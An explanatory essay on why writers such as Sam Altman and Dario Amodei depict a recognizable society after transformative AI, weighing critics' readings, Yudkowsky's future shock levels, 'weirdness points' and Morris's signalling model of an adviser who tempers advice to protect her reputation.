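# Why Authors Depict a Familiar Society After Transformative AI, and How Far to Believe Them

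## What does it mean to depict a recognizable society after transformative AI?

A depiction of society after transformative AI is any text that shows how people will live once AI has changed the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. These texts include essays by company heads, scenarios by forecasters, stories by novelists and policy papers by firms. In many of them, AI cures diseases, runs factories and does research at superhuman speed, while people vote, go to work, own houses and raise children much as they do in 2026. A reader who wants to learn about the future from such a text has to ask why the author kept so much of society the same. The author may expect it to stay the same, but there are other possible reasons, and some would make the text much weaker evidence.

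### Transformative AI and AGI

In 2016, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) defined "transformative AI" as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser writes that most people who encountered this definition pictured something far smaller, perhaps because so many speakers were already promising a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than anything around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

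The definition does not settle which parts of life would change. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared several definitions and found it unclear what would count as a radical change to society, welfare, wealth or power. The industrial revolution moved much work from homes and fields into factories, yet marriage, courts and private landownership survived it. A society could therefore still be familiar after transformative AI. But an author who shows the present with better gadgets has described a smaller change than transformative AI.

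As LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) refers to what a system can do, whereas "transformative" refers to effects on the world. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The economist Kaushik Basu defines it more strictly, as AI that can do any human cognitive task (Basu, in *why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society*). Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, called AGI "a weakly defined term" and used it to mean AI that can work at a human level on increasingly complex problems in many fields. The term also has a contractual meaning between OpenAI and Microsoft, which Altman said in a footnote he was not reinterpreting. Superintelligence, the word Altman now uses more, means AI that outperforms people at all kinds of tasks.

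The difference between what AI can do and how much it has changed society matters for judging depictions. An author can say without contradiction that AGI exists and that society has barely changed, if firms and households have been slow to use it.

### Stated and unstated continuity

A society is recognizable if a present-day reader would find its government, law, property, work, family life and daily routine familiar. An author can describe a change to any of these six parts, say outright that it stays the same (stated continuity), or leave it out. When an author leaves a part out, readers tend to assume it works as it does in their own world, and the result is unstated continuity.

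A reader can hold an author to the claim that society will stay familiar only if the author makes it. Otherwise the reader is largely the one supplying the familiar society, and the author may believe something quite different. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, argued in a Harvard lecture in October 2026 that this happens on a large scale. In the published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he says the technology industry has plenty of visions of future machines but no positive vision of future institutions. He most often encounters the view that humans will lose their primacy in the world, which people mostly leave unsaid. This is one insider's impression, and he was speaking for himself rather than for the company. If he is right, though, a reader who takes his colleagues' silence to mean that they expect parliaments and payrolls to continue is assuming the opposite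 of what they believe.

Familiar institutions can also survive after they stop giving people power. Ball warns in *These Parchment Barriers*, written a few weeks earlier, that people can be on their way to losing power while they still vote for their representatives. He argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and that automation could remove that need without anyone repealing a constitution. He also wants human institutions to stay in charge even if they evolve into something that would look "alien" today. A depiction could therefore show a society that has every outward feature of democracy but no self-government, or one that governs itself in a form no present-day reader would recognize.

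### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity", which he posted on his personal blog on 10 June 2025, illustrates these categories. It is just under 2,000 words long and has had nearly 600,000 readers, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). A "singularity" is roughly the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and "takeoff" is the acceleration that leads to it.

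Altman opens by saying that the takeoff has started and humanity is close to building superintelligence. He expects systems with novel insights in 2026 and thinks robots that do real-world tasks may come in 2027. He then expects several feedback loops to reinforce one another. AI speeds up AI research, perhaps enough to fit a decade's work into a year or a month. People build the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, and those robots then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centers. By 2035, he suggests, the world might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonizing space the next.

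His remarks about society are scattered through the same pages. Sorted by part, they come to this:

| Part of society | What Altman keeps | What he changes | What he leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Countries still exist, and society still takes collective decisions | A new social contract, which arrives gradually over decades | Elections, legislatures, armies |
| Law | Users act within "broad bounds" that society sets | Nothing specific | Courts, police, liability |
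| Property | People go on acquiring things, and the things get better | Great wealth; intelligence costs little more than electricity | Who owns the robots and data centers; taxes |
| Work | Jobs, which he hopes will exist even in a thousand years | Whole classes of jobs disappear | Wages; how people live between one job and the next |
| Family | People love their families | Nothing specific | Marriage, births, the raising of children |
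| Daily routine | Games, creativity, swimming in lakes; many people live "in much the same way" | Some people "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces | How people fill the hours that work used to take |

The stated continuity is mostly in private life. Altman predicts both change and continuity in work. Government, law and property get only a phrase or two each, although a self-building robot economy would seem to strain them most, partly because somebody has to own the robots.

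In "Three Observations", a February 2025 post, Altman warned that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up", expected that the price of land might rise dramatically, and floated a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He also named mass surveillance by authoritarian governments as the other likely path. In his June essay, he dropped most of this and kept only a general wish to spread access widely and keep superintelligence from becoming too concentrated. The June essay's thin treatment of property therefore cannot be due to his never having considered the subject.

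OpenAI filled in part of the gap in April 2026 with a twelve-page policy paper on preparing for superintelligence. The paper proposed a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, taxes on companies' AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay, The Decoder reported. It also proposed fast-response safety-net programs and quicker construction of the electrical grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). A present-day voter would recognize all of these proposals. But a country that pays its citizens out of a national AI fund is further from the present than a reader would have guessed from the 2025 essay, which left such changes out.

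Altman writes that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", but that in other very important ways they are "likely going to be wildly different" from any earlier time. He is more confident of the change than of the continuity. His February post had a similar list of things people would still do (fall in love, create families, get in fights online, hike), but there it illustrated a much smaller claim, that life in 2025 would go on mostly as it had in 2024. In June he applied the list, without the online fights, to the 2030s.

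### What critics made of it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, responds to the sentence about families and lakes in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He points out that people did all those things in 1000 BCE, and plausibly in 100,000 BCE. This test of sameness is so weak that passing it means only that people in the 2030s will be alive.

This seems right about that sentence. It would have been true under the pharaohs, it is true today in both democracies and dictatorships, and it could be true in a world run entirely by AI systems. It does rule out human extinction, which matters a great deal to someone who fears extinction as Mowshowitz does, but it contains no information about government, law, property or work.

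Altman makes stronger claims about jobs, arguing that people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz answers that earlier tools made people more capable, whereas a superintelligence would do both the old jobs and the new ones. He cites chess, where for a short time a human and a machine together could beat a machine alone, until the human no longer added anything. He doesn't understand how anyone can expect robots within a few years and superintelligence by 2035, yet still expect people to mostly carry on as usual. He wonders whether a "semantic stop sign" keeps authors from working out the obvious implications.

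Altman and Mowshowitz are closer on one point than the tone suggests. Altman's best argument for lasting jobs is that people care about other people and not much about machines. Mowshowitz allows an exception for things that only count if a human does them. They disagree partly about how much of an economy that exception could cover, and neither tries to estimate it.

James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favor of faster growth and technology, was more interested in the essay's purpose. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and reads the piece as a counternarrative to rising anxiety. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had just warned of 20 percent unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56 percent of experts. On this reading,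 Altman makes radical change easier to accept by presenting it as inevitable and incremental. Pethokoukis is himself sympathetic to the gentle thesis, because important technologies have usually taken a while to raise productivity, so he is not attributing a motive in order to dismiss the conclusion. His evidence is the essay's timing and phrasing, and he says he is guessing about what Altman knew. The February post weakens the argument from timing a little, since Altman made similar claims in it before Amodei's warning.

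Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, also noticed this mixture, and called it typical of Altman to hype AGI and downplay its arrival in the same essay. Ars Technica described the essay's central thesis as AI being all upside. That is unfair, because Altman concedes that whole classes of jobs will be lost and lists safety problems still to solve.

A year later, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune, compared Altman's singularity with the one that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made popular in 2005. Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. In the article's account, Kurzweil's singularity is an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress, whereas Altman's begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems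 normal, so each new capability can pass for another sign that it has arrived. Altman announced in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". His use of the word includes ordinary life, at least for the early stages. Readers who assume Kurzweil's meaning will find the calm of Altman's essay stranger than he does, and some of its apparent tameness comes from this difference in definition.

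Altman's tone has changed since June 2025, when he hoped that humanity would pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". He planned to solve alignment (getting AI systems to act on what people really want) and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and he proposed no limit on it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 he called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. He also said that it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

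### Possible explanations

Five explanations give the author a reason for keeping society familiar:

- Credibility: the author leaves out the strangest expectations so that readers will take the rest seriously, a concern that Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, voices about "sci-fi" talk.
- Reassurance: the author wants to calm the public, or to give regulators less cause to act.
- Storytelling: readers struggle to follow characters and events through a society they do not understand, so the author gives them one they do.
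- Commercial interest: the author or the author's employer gains if customers, investors and partners picture a future in which their own position survives.
- Sincere belief: the author thinks that institutions and habits change slowly, however capable the machines become.

Failure of imagination is also a cause, though not a motive. An author who cannot think of a different kind of family or state will depict the present kind without deciding to.

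Several of these can be true of one text, and "The Gentle Singularity" may be an example. Mowshowitz reads its closing lines as "don't regulate me", and he quotes the writer Daniel Faggella, who excuses Altman because "the incentives make it hard to say otherwise". But Altman may also believe what he wrote. In an interview of August 2026, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarizes in Chinese, he said that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected AI to reshuffle the software industry quickly, and that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He used himself as an example, saying that he has OpenAI's coding agent at hand but still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list as he has for twenty years. The interview came fourteen months after the essay, so it is better evidence of what he had concluded by 2026 than of what he believed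 when he wrote the essay.

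## What reasons do authors themselves give for keeping the picture tame?

Critics had to guess why Altman wrote about families and lakes, but Amodei explained more of his reasoning. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace", published in October 2024, eight months before Altman's, describes at length how the world might look if powerful AI goes well. It begins by listing the kinds of writing about the future that he wanted to avoid. The word "tame" comes from one of its footnotes.

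Most people would not call the future Amodei describes tame. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies, each ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He thinks that in its first five to ten years it could, among other things, prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. But national governments, elections and judges all survive in his account, and he supposes that after the advances in neuroscience the world may "not be visibly different on the outside".

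### The rules Amodei set himself

Amodei starts by giving four reasons why he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI. One is that market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depend on what people do about them, so time spent on the risks achieves more. This is a reason to write about the risks instead, and it has no bearing on how he describes a good future once he decides to. The other three reasons do affect his description, because they are pitfalls he promises to do his best to avoid in the essay.

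Amodei did not want to look like a propagandist. He writes that an AI company that talks about the wonders of AI can seem to be distracting people from the downsides, and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what you have already invested in. This concern mainly affects how often an author brings up the benefits and how much he says against them. It shows in the section on peace and governance, where Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy and warns that it will probably improve propaganda and surveillance. The same concern could also lead an author to understate a claim he believes, because the largest promises sound most like advertising. Amodei can't have applied it very strictly in that way, since he left in the 150-year lifespan.

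Amodei also wanted to avoid grandiosity. He dislikes hearing the heads of AI companies talk like prophets whose mission is to bring about the world after AGI single-handedly, and he thinks it dangerous to put practical technological goals in religious terms. This rule about tone also affects who acts in the future he depicts. If no company may be the hero, somebody else has to distribute the medicines and keep the peace, and he gives this work to governments, philanthropists, voters and a coalition of democracies. He may think these are the people who will do it, but the rule favors a future full of familiar institutions either way. He follows this rule less well at the end, where he expects many people to be moved to tears and finds "transcendent beauty" in the prospect.

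The rule against "sci-fi" baggage matters most for the question of familiarity. Amodei thinks the small community that discusses radical AI futures does so in an off-putting tone, with uploaded minds (human brains copied into software), space exploration and a general cyberpunk atmosphere, and that this makes readers take the claims less seriously. He also thinks the atmosphere brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. He says explicitly that he is not disputing whether such technologies are possible or likely, so the rule is about tone. He follows it in his own vocabulary, writing "powerful AI" because he thinks "AGI" has picked up too much hype.

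But Amodei avoids sounding like someone who talks about space colonies by leaving them out. He mentions space exploration only in his list of pitfalls, so a reader can't tell whether he expects it within ten years, later or never. He is clearer about mind uploading. In two sentences, he says that he intentionally left it out, that it is almost certainly possible in principle, and that technical and social obstacles probably put it outside his five-to-ten-year window. A reader therefore knows what he believes about it and why leaving it out doesn't affect the forecast.

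He makes one exception near the end, where he discusses the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels. He admits in a footnote that he is "breaking my own rule" and explains that science fiction is one of the few sources of expansive thought experiments about the future.

These rules do not explain everything Amodei leaves out. If people lived to 150, five generations of a family could be alive together, and marriage, inheritance and careers would presumably change. He discusses what longer lives would do for the finances of Social Security and Medicare, but not what they would do to marriage or inheritance. None of his rules excludes those subjects, which have nothing to do with propaganda or cyberpunk. The limits of his expertise, which he acknowledges, are a better explanation for the omission. He has worked professionally in biology and neuroscience, calls himself an informed amateur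 in economic development, and hopes that experts in several fields will write a better version. He says his section on work is short because he lacks clear answers. He expects the present economic setup to stop making sense in the long run, but he can't say what would replace it. The possibilities he offers include a universal basic income and an economy of AI systems that distributes resources to people.

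Amodei argues for the pace of change on separate grounds. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because more intelligence helps only until something else limits progress. He names five such limits: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells, for example, take a certain time to grow no matter how intelligent the biologist is. He guesses that AI could speed up the major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, fitting fifty to a hundred years of progress into five to ten. He is open to a thousand years' progress in that period, but very skeptical of a hundred years' progress in a single year. He also thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but with less effect than readers might imagine, because the other limits would remain. Readers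 may find these arguments weak, but none of them depends on a wish to avoid sounding odd.

### "Tame is good"

The footnote is attached to a sentence where Amodei calls his predictions radical by most standards other than science fiction's and says he means them "earnestly and sincerely". He expects a minority of readers to find the picture "pretty tame" and advises them to "touch grass", internet slang for going outside and regaining perspective. His more important point is that "tame is good from a societal perspective". He thinks people can handle only so much change at once, and that the pace he describes is probably close to the most society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

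This could be read as a claim that society will change at about this pace, that it should, or that readers can take in only this much. Suppose AI could deliver a century of progress in biology in two years. Someone who thinks society will change at Amodei's pace expects that progress to take ten years anyway. Someone who thinks only that it should would want governments or companies to slow it to ten years, and might fear that they won't. An author who thinks only that readers can't take in more would expect it to take two years but write that it will take ten.

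In the footnote, Amodei says that a tame pace is good, and he supports this with a claim about how much change a society can absorb. That claim doesn't show that the pace will be tame, because extremely turbulent change can still happen. A forecast would also need to identify who or what would hold change back. Amodei suggests one possibility elsewhere in the essay, where he says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws, harm people or mess up society to get things done. He doesn't connect the two passages or give a probability that this restraint would work.

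The footnote contains no claim about readers, because the "people" who can handle only so much are those living through the change. Amodei's remarks on science fiction come closer. There he says that a certain tone makes readers dismiss a claim, but he does not say that he made the claim smaller.

Amodei bases his predicted pace of change largely on how long experiments take, yet it comes out close to the fastest pace society can tolerate, even though how fast cells grow does not depend on how much upheaval the public will accept. The two might match by luck, or because he counted human laws and habits among the limits on progress. He might also have chosen the estimate he found desirable from several defensible ones. Readers can't tell from the essay which explanation is right.

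### The dispute on LessWrong

Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many members expect much stranger futures, argued about the footnote and about whether the essay was honest. One commenter, RobertM, credited Amodei with sharing his thinking better than Altman recently had, but the phrase "touch grass" puzzled him. Many people at Anthropic had reviewed the essay, and he guessed that more than a fifth of the company's first 150 or so employees, and maybe half, would find its scenario tame. He wondered why Amodei would have hired so many people who needed to touch grass. His leading hypothesis was that the remark was a jab meant to signal that Amodei and Anthropic were allied with "Serious People". He did not think Amodei considered the stranger scenarios implausible.

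RobertM gave probabilities only for the alternatives to this hypothesis. He saw a 20 percent chance that he was substantially mistaken about the early employees, and a 1 percent chance that Anthropic had actively tried to avoid hiring people with such expectations. He gave another 20 percent to the possibility that he was right about the employees but Amodei sincerely thought the "sci-fi" scenarios extremely unlikely. In that case, he saw a 20 percent chance that Amodei had not cared what his early employees believed on the subject, and a 60 percent chance that Amodei would have slightly preferred people without such beliefs but cared more about technical talent. The two main alternatives leave about 60 percent for signaling and anything else. RobertM called these estimates "not very well considered", so they are best read as a ranking.

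His list also omits the possibility that an author expects mind uploading and space colonies in twenty years rather than ten. That author would write a tame essay about the first decade without signaling anything or considering the stranger scenarios implausible. What Amodei says about uploading fits this quite well.

Ben Pace objected even to RobertM's compliment. He thought the essay was not much less deceptive than what Altman had been writing, then edited his comment to add that it was at least "filtered". Evidence is filtered when someone with a reason to leave things out chooses which true statements to make. Pace thought Amodei had chosen to share the beliefs that would best help build a positive story about AI, rather than those that would best help an average person understand it.

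As evidence, Pace reported that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's, that "existential" and "existentially" appeared only three times, and that Anthropic always spoke of "catastrophic" risk, which can mean damage of $100 million. Yet Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI, had now written a long and readable essay on the benefits. Another commenter pointed out that Amodei had called existential risk a serious possibility in written testimony to Congress and had signed a public statement about it. Someone else suggested that nuance is easily lost in writing for a large audience. Pace answered that he wanted to know why the pattern ran through everything Anthropic published, not just this essay.

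Amodei had already conceded part of the charge by telling readers that he chose his material for a purpose. He says that he is describing what happens "if everything goes right", and that people need an inspiring vision because fear is not enough to motivate them. Pace's stronger charge, that Anthropic as a whole said less about extinction than its leaders believed, needs evidence from outside the essay. Pace also doubted, with some sarcasm, that Amodei would soon write an equally thorough account of the dangers. Amodei did publish a long essay on them, *The Adolescence of Technology*, but only in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and work. That makes it somewhat less likely that the 2024 essay concealed a different view of the risks, though it doesn't show how strange a future Amodei expected.

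Ryan Greenblatt objected to the forecasting in Amodei's essay. He wanted to know how fast industry and energy production could grow, since he thought everything else in the essay depended on it. If AI beat the best human experts in 2027 and whoever was in control went as fast as possible, he expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. That would be far more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth provides. He thought Amodei was assuming that AI would stay only a bit smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, and he saw no argument for this. Another commenter pointed him to the footnote about AI that helps build better AI, but doubted anyone could be confident that Amodei's limits couldn't be overcome. Greenblatt added that if Amodei expected people to slow progress down on purpose, it would be good to say so.

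This demand is fair, because what happens if people hold AI back and what happens if they don't are separate forecasts. A reader who confuses them will misjudge how much people would have to hold AI back for society to stay familiar. In *AI #86*, Mowshowitz read the essay in much this way, as an outline of what powerful AI could do given years of "relative normality" in other respects. On that reading, the recognizable society is one of the essay's premises, so the essay can't be evidence for it.

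### The reply from inside Anthropic

Drake Thomas, who worked on Anthropic's pretraining team at the time, replied to RobertM that he thought "touch grass" was aimed at people who find the essay's contents tame, not at people who think stranger things are possible. He read the lines about what society can absorb as a prediction that something tamer is likely because, although things could plausibly go much faster, humanity as a whole probably doesn't want that. This reading supplies the step from "should" to "will" that Amodei had left out. Thomas did not defend the wording. He thought it correct to consider really crazy scenarios plausible on short timescales and likely on long ones, and he thought the essay was wrong if it disparages people who think so.

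Thomas said that Amodei was writing for newcomers, not for people who had already worked out how long it would take to dismantle the planet Mercury. Amodei wanted to bring these readers to about level 2 on a "future shock" scale, which runs to 4 and ranks how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly, according to Thomas. Thomas did not think it was dishonest to leave out stranger futures. As far as he knew, everything in the essay honestly reflected what Amodei believed, though he claimed no special insight.

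Thomas himself thinks that if AI is aligned, the world will likely get nanotechnology, self-copying space probes and Dyson spheres (shells of solar collectors around a star), among other things. He put the chance of this happening within the essay's five to ten years at 30 to 40 percent, assuming that powerful AI comes from roughly present methods. For the other 60 to 70 percent of cases, where technology stays within Amodei's limits, he said the essay described his 80th percentile by quality of outcome fairly well. He therefore treats it as a good case rather than the most likely one, since he expected four out of five such futures to turn out worse.

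Greenblatt replied that a slowdown would require unprecedented international coordination over a technology of immense economic and military value. He thought that most readers would not realize the essay assumed a slowdown, if it did. Another reader asked how a slowdown fits with Amodei's statement that powerful market forces drive AI development.

Thomas agreed that coordination was unlikely until one actor or coalition had a substantial lead, but he thought such a lead reasonably likely. He sketched six ways in which the decade might turn out no stranger than Amodei's:

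- Methods for aligning AI fail for much smarter systems, and the existing aligned AI won't design unaligned successors.
- AI systems advise governments to settle some subtle philosophical questions before going further.
- A dominant power, run by ordinary politicians, doesn't want crazy things to happen fast.
- AI makes coordination easier, and countries agree to slow down.
- Self-improvement that preserves alignment is much slower than unrestricted self-improvement, and people accept the delay.
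- Experiments, zoning restrictions and regulations simply take a long time.

Only the last of these resembles Amodei's main argument. In the other five, people or AI systems choose to go slower than they could, which is the assumption Greenblatt wanted Amodei to state.

After this exercise, Thomas decided that his odds had been too low. He now saw a 50 to 60 percent chance that, a decade after the first powerful AI, the world would have mind uploads and use energy on a scale between a planet's and a star's. This range is not strictly comparable with his earlier one, because he named different technologies and fixed the date at ten years, but he presented it as a correction. He also accepted that critics could fairly fault the essay for not noting where it might be too cautious or might assume a deliberate slowdown.

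Thomas was an employee defending his chief executive, which is a reason to discount his assurance that Amodei was sincere. His numbers are harder to dismiss because they are awkward for the essay. He thought the essay was honest, but he also thought there was about an even chance that the decade it covers would be far stranger than it describes.

### What a stated reason proves

Amodei's list of pitfalls he wants to avoid shows that he chose what to include, and how to put it, with his readers' reactions in mind. There is little reason to doubt this, since he did not have to admit it and the admission gave his critics material. But it does not show that he disbelieves what he kept. An author may want to avoid sounding like a prophet whether he expects exactly the future he depicts or something far stranger, so that wish is weak evidence of what he expects. A statement of what he believes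 about something he left out would be better evidence. Amodei makes one about mind uploading. RobertM and Pace did not cite one in which he contradicts his essay.

Because Amodei admits to a rule against science fiction, his omission of space travel is hardly evidence that he doesn't expect any soon. He might well have left it out either way. The rule weakens his bold claims much less as evidence of what he expects. He kept the 150-year lifespan even though his rules gave him reasons to drop or soften it.

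## Do authors who expect radical change say less than they believe?

Amodei kept space colonies out of his essay partly so that readers would take the rest of it seriously. By then, people who expect radical change had been giving one another similar advice for 25 years. An author who follows it may describe a recognizable society while expecting a much stranger one. This is hard to detect because it requires comparing a published text with the author's private beliefs. But economists have worked out when an honest person has reason to hold back, and climate scientists have made predictions old enough to compare with what happened.

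### Shock levels and weirdness points

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, published "Future Shock Levels" in 1999. The scale sorts people by the strangest technology they can contemplate calmly:

- Level 0: the technology of everyday life
- Level 1: virtual reality, living to a hundred
- Level 2: medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering
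- Level 3: nanotechnology, human-level AI, mind uploading
- Level 4: the singularity, and with it the end of human life in its present form

Yudkowsky used the scale to warn enthusiasts against explaining too much at once. His rule of thumb was that people respond with enthusiasm to an idea one level above their own, and with either wild enthusiasm or disbelief to an idea two levels above. An idea three levels above frightens them, and he joked that at four levels they may burn the speaker at the stake.

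He placed most of the public at level 0. An author writing for them could safely predict virtual reality and hundred-year lives, could risk predicting an end to aging, and should leave out uploaded minds. Courts, elections and payrolls would look much the same in that author's account. The same author, with the same forecasts, could describe a far stranger society to specialists. If Amodei was aiming at about level 2, as his employee Drake Thomas thought, the strangeness of his essay partly reflects the readers he had in mind.

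Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, a short notice from an organization that promotes nanotechnology, suggests the milder method of rewording level 4 ideas to make them friendlier to newcomers. An author who changes only the wording, as Amodei did with "powerful AI", withholds nothing from the reader, but Amodei did withhold something when he kept silent about space travel.

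The scale measures how calmly a person takes an idea, which people easily confuse with believing it. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone used the scale to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant it to describe what no longer shocked them. A commenter on *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* added that he could comfortably discuss any scenario, however wild, without believing it would happen. So years spent among people who talk about uploaded minds do not show that an author who writes a tame essay secretly believes in them.

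Peter Hurford gave similar advice to effective altruists in 2014, in *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and often reach unusual conclusions. Hurford argued that one strange trait makes everything else about a person seem strange, and that being normal in most ways makes a single strange belief easier to accept. He concluded that people should treat others' tolerance for strangeness as limited and choose which oddities to use it on. He later added that social psychologists already called this "idiosyncrasy credits".

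If readers will accept only a limited number of strange claims, an author who predicts superintelligence within a few years has little room for more, and has to keep families, jobs and parliaments ordinary. Authors who make bolder claims about machines should therefore describe more conventional societies. "The Gentle Singularity" fits this prediction quite well, since it describes robots that build other robots alongside people who still swim in lakes. But an author who sincerely thinks robots will change faster than families could have written the same thing.

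Hurford did not claim to have shown that the budget exists. He described himself as skeptical, thought the evidence just strong enough to be worth considering, and expected to make only minor changes to his own life. He also asked for a literature review and for market research on how odd outsiders found each belief.

*The economy of weirdness* also considers the possibility that strange views divide an audience. Someone who wants to abolish the minimum wage gains some admirers and some enemies. Any further free-market proposals will mostly please the people who already approve, so each one does less harm to their reputation than the one before. An author who needs only a devoted following therefore benefits from being thoroughly strange. The heads of AI companies need the support of legislators, customers and the general public, so they have more to lose. But the same reasoning is grounds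 for caution about blunt authors, because shocking forecasts may raise their standing with the readers they care about.

### Why an honest adviser gives the safe answer

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, uses a formal model to work out what a listener should conclude from a speaker who adjusts what she says to her audience. He starts with a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She is not racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a poor way to address racism. Racists oppose it too, so if she says what she thinks, the policy maker will consider her more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is wrong, even though she and the policy maker want the same outcomes and she cares about her reputation only because she wants him to listen next time.

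The model has two rounds, each with a new question:

1. The true answer is 0 or 1, with equal probability. The adviser receives a hint, which is correct with probability γ, somewhere between one half and certainty.
2. The listener believes with probability λ that the adviser is honest and wants what he wants. Otherwise she is biased and wants him to believe in 1 as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. So 1 is the suspect answer and 0 the safe one.
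3. The adviser announces 0 or 1. Talking costs her nothing, and she cannot prove what her hint was.
4. The listener chooses an action, and his loss is the square of its distance from the true answer. His best choice is a number equal to his probability that the answer is 1.
5. The truth comes out, and he revises his opinion of the adviser.

Morris solves the game backward. In the last round, the adviser no longer needs to protect her reputation, so an honest adviser reports her hint and a biased one always says 1. A listener who hears 0 knows that the adviser is honest, and his probability for 1 falls to 1 − γ. If he hears 1, his probability rises to (1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ). This probability grows with λ, so an adviser with a better reputation has more influence.

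Now suppose that an honest adviser also tells the truth in the first round. A biased adviser must be saying 1 more often than she does, because otherwise it would cost her nothing to say it more. Call ν the probability that a biased adviser says 1 after a hint of 0. If an adviser says 1 and turns out to be right, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability) gives her new reputation as

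λγ / [λγ + (1 − λ)(γ + (1 − γ)ν)]

which is lower than λ whenever ν is above zero. She loses standing although she was right, because a biased adviser would have been even more likely to give that answer.

Some numbers make the size of the loss clearer. Suppose the listener starts out 80 percent sure that the adviser is honest, hints are correct 75 percent of the time, and a biased adviser always says 1. (Morris finds that she does always say it at this accuracy if both rounds matter equally to her.) The formulas then give these results:

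| First answer | Truth | Listener's confidence that she is honest | His probability for 1 if she says 1 next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (suspect) | 1 | 75% | 65% |
| 1 (suspect) | 0 | 50% | 58% |
| 0 (safe) | either | 100% | 75% |

The safe answer is better for her reputation even when it is wrong. She can still tell the truth if the present question matters more to her than the later one, but if the later one matters enough, Morris proves that the listener learns nothing in the first round. Honest advisers say 0 more often to protect their reputations, so an answer of 1 looks worse and is less convincing. Biased advisers then have less reason to say 1, until neither answer carries any information.

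In less extreme cases, the safe answer still carries some information. Suppose the hints are still right 75 percent of the time and the biased adviser still always says 1, but honest advisers who get a hint of 1 say 0 half the time. A listener who takes a 0 at face value gives 1 a 25 percent chance. The right figure is 42 percent, because some of the advisers who said 0 had seen evidence for 1. If honest advisers suppressed every hint of 1, the right figure would be 50 percent, the same as before the listener heard the answer.

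The listener in Morris's model knows how often advisers hold back and allows for it. He still has less information than he could, but his decisions are unbiased on average. A real reader who has never considered that authors might hold back will lean toward the safe answer, so the author's caution misleads that reader as well as leaving them less informed.

Morris's result depends on "soft" information that an expert cannot prove, such as an overall judgment. This assumption suits forecasts about society in 2035, which are mostly of this kind. He also assumes that an honest adviser gets no satisfaction from telling the truth for its own sake, and admits that one who did would be more likely to speak out. Communication breaks down completely only when the present question matters little compared with later ones. We should therefore expect an author to hold back more in a general essay, on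 which no decision depends, than in advice on a particular law.

For AI, the model's most important assumption is that listeners suspect bias in only one direction. But someone who writes about AI may look like a promoter if the future they describe is too dramatic, or like an apologist for the industry if it is too calm. Morris considers an adviser who might be biased either way. She can tell the truth when there are only two possible answers, but he expects messages to cluster in the middle when the range is wider. An essay that predicts miraculous medicine and ordinary elections is a middling answer in that sense, although an author could also arrive at it by sincere argument.

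### The forecaster who might be a crank

A forecaster who writes about Dyson spheres fears looking foolish more than looking biased. Morris (1997) models this fear in an earlier draft, where the bad adviser is an "honest fool" who always reports what he observes, though his observations are unreliable. In one example, a competent scientist observes something very surprising in her laboratory. Poor scientists report surprising results more often than good ones, so she may keep quiet until she has built a reputation on more conventional findings. Morris concludes that a good adviser who fears being taken for a fool has a reason to lie only if the finding is very surprising.

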